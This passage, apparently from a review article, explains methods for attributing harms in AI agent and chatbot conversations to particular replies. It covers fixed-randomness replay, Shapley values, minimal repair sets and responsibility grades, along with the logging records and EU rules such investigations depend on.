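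*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examines the alternative of keeping the later randomness fixed. In a simple simulated agent, step 2 retrieves information, and step 4 takes an action that follows the information 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Steps 1 and 3 do nothing. The retrieval and the action are each worth half a point, and both earned it in the recorded run.

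| Step redrawn | Average change in score, new luck afterwards | Average change in score, original luck afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (action) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new luck, an irrelevant step looks exactly as important as the retrieval. Keeping the original luck removes this error. An unedited-replay control that starts from the same step would also remove it, because the later luck would vary on both sides of the comparison. The control gives 0 for both irrelevant steps and −0.45 for the retrieval. In conversations, researchers can't hold the user's luck fixed, but they can still run a control.

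An estimated effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was harmless. Keeping the original luck can make effects cancel. In about one run in ten, the action did the opposite of what the retrieved information implied. In those runs, changing the retrieval gains half a point and loses half a point, so the total effect is zero even though the retrieval affects the score. Redrawing also gives zero if the agent always makes the same choice at a step, because the new draw never differs from the old one.

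Shah's rule and Mahale's measure also identify different steps. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always selected the action, but in 52 of those runs the retrieval had the largest effect with the original luck. Mahale argues that both answers are defensible, because one is the step where the outcome became inevitable and the other is the step where the difference came from. An investigator has to state which they mean.

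### When several replies share the blame

Suppose the assistant agrees with a user at turn four and again at turn nine, and either agreement alone would have been enough to make the user resign. Changing only one of these replies would not prevent the resignation, because the other would still cause it. Testing one reply at a time would therefore identify neither as a cause, although changing both would have prevented the resignation. If the user needed both agreements to resign, changing either one would prevent the resignation, so the same test would attribute the full effect to each reply.

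| Agreements kept | Resigns if either is enough | Resigns if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Turn four only | Yes | No |
| Turn nine only | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The Shapley value handles such cases by adding the replies one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the outcome:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier replies and i) − v(earlier replies)]

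Here v is the probability of the harm when the assistant keeps a given set of its original replies, and "earlier" means earlier in the order of adding. If either agreement is enough, the one we add first accounts for the whole effect, and if both are needed, the one we add second does. Each gets half the credit in both cases. *SAVOIR* (2026), which divides credit among a dialogue's utterances this way, lists the method's attractive properties. For example, the shares add up to the total effect, and a reply that never changes anything gets no credit.

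Shah estimates v by keeping some steps as they were, having the agent redo the others, and counting failures. To test the method, Shah built a simulation that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that a redrawn step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time. The chance of failure is therefore 0.09 if both steps are redrawn, 0.30 if one is kept as it was, and 1 if both are. Each step's exact share is

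½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91. The single-step method also found the decisive step in a separate test that had only one. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are known, but the simulations were tiny and included no conversation.

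They also didn't include a failure that either of two steps would have caused on its own. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested 70 such cases with simulated payment agents that lost money after messages went missing or arrived late. Repairing one message at a time never identified the causes, while the Shapley value always did. Searching for the smallest set of messages that would prevent the loss if repaired together also identified them every time. Over a larger group of episodes, this search needed an average of 2.3 reruns per episode, compared with 280 for the Shapley value. The agents followed fixed rules, so one rerun per set gave an exact answer. A language model would need many reruns per set.

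The smallest-set method also gives a company more useful information. Half the credit each could mean that fixing one reply would have prevented the harm, or that it had to fix both. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a grade that separates these cases:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the number of other replies that would have to change before this one made the difference. Each agreement gets ½ if either was enough and 1 if both were needed, so the grades need not add up to 1.

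Both approaches are harder to apply to long conversations. Twenty replies have about a million possible combinations, although Shah reduces the work by sampling orders at random. The combinations may also be unnatural, as when the assistant questions the user at turn four and then sends the original turn-nine reply, "As I said, you should go for it". Mahale measured a similar problem in the four-step simulation, where the agent would have chosen the original action only about 10 per cent of the time after a changed retrieval. In a conversation, a simulated user would also have to react to each combination.

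In some cases, no reply is responsible for the harm. Du and Chen gave judge models 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was to blame and allowed the answer "none", but the models named a culprit every time. Du and Chen also distinguish causing harm from being at fault. If an assistant's sensible question about money leads someone to find their savings and make a disastrous move abroad, the question may have been a necessary cause, but the assistant did nothing wrong. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the rules that agents were supposed to follow, the verdict on who was at fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

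### The records an investigation would need

All of these calculations need good records. Mahale sets out twelve requirements for AI agents, most of which also make sense for chatbots. The main ones follow.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Every step in order, with its full input and output | To restore the exact history before a reply |
| The key that generated each random draw | To repeat the model's luck on another branch |
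| The probabilities at each draw | To keep two branches as similar as possible |
| Model version, software and hardware | To tell a real effect from a technical difference |
| Anything the system looked up, and when | To avoid comparing replies under different conditions |
| The rule that defines the outcome | To stop a judge model's inconsistency from looking like an effect |

A saved random seed is not enough to reproduce a reply exactly. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts, because the load on the server slightly changed the arithmetic. The key for each random draw must also depend only on the run, the step and the repetition. Otherwise, an extra word on one branch shifts all the later random numbers. Building this in from the start takes almost no extra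 work, but nobody can add it after an incident.

Saving the probabilities takes a lot of storage, but it can make the two branches pick the same token much more often. Suppose changing a reply moves 18 per cent of the probability from some next tokens to others. The best coupling, which requires the probabilities from both branches, still picks the same token in both 82 per cent of the time. In Mahale's simulations, a simpler method that reuses one random number did so 63 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but only 0.4 per cent with 100,000. Mahale used artificial probabilities, so the figures for real models may differ.

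According to Mahale, EU law doesn't yet require such records. Since August 2026, the AI Act has given people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, such as credit scoring. Its logging duties for those systems start only in December 2027, and it sets no minimum content for most of the systems' logs. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for as little as six months. Mahale wants both kept for the same length of time. No provider has tried the proposed specification, and Mahale planned to test whether ordinary logs point to the true causes but had no live system to test on.

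In a lawsuit, each side may also doubt that the other's logs are genuine. Du and Chen have every agent sign its messages and store them in a record that shows whether someone has altered or removed an entry. In their tests, forged messages failed the check and didn't affect the verdict. But signatures don't protect people's privacy, and a chatbot's logs can contain the most private things a person has ever written. Mahale acknowledges that storing logs for ten years may conflict with EU data-protection law and leaves the question open.
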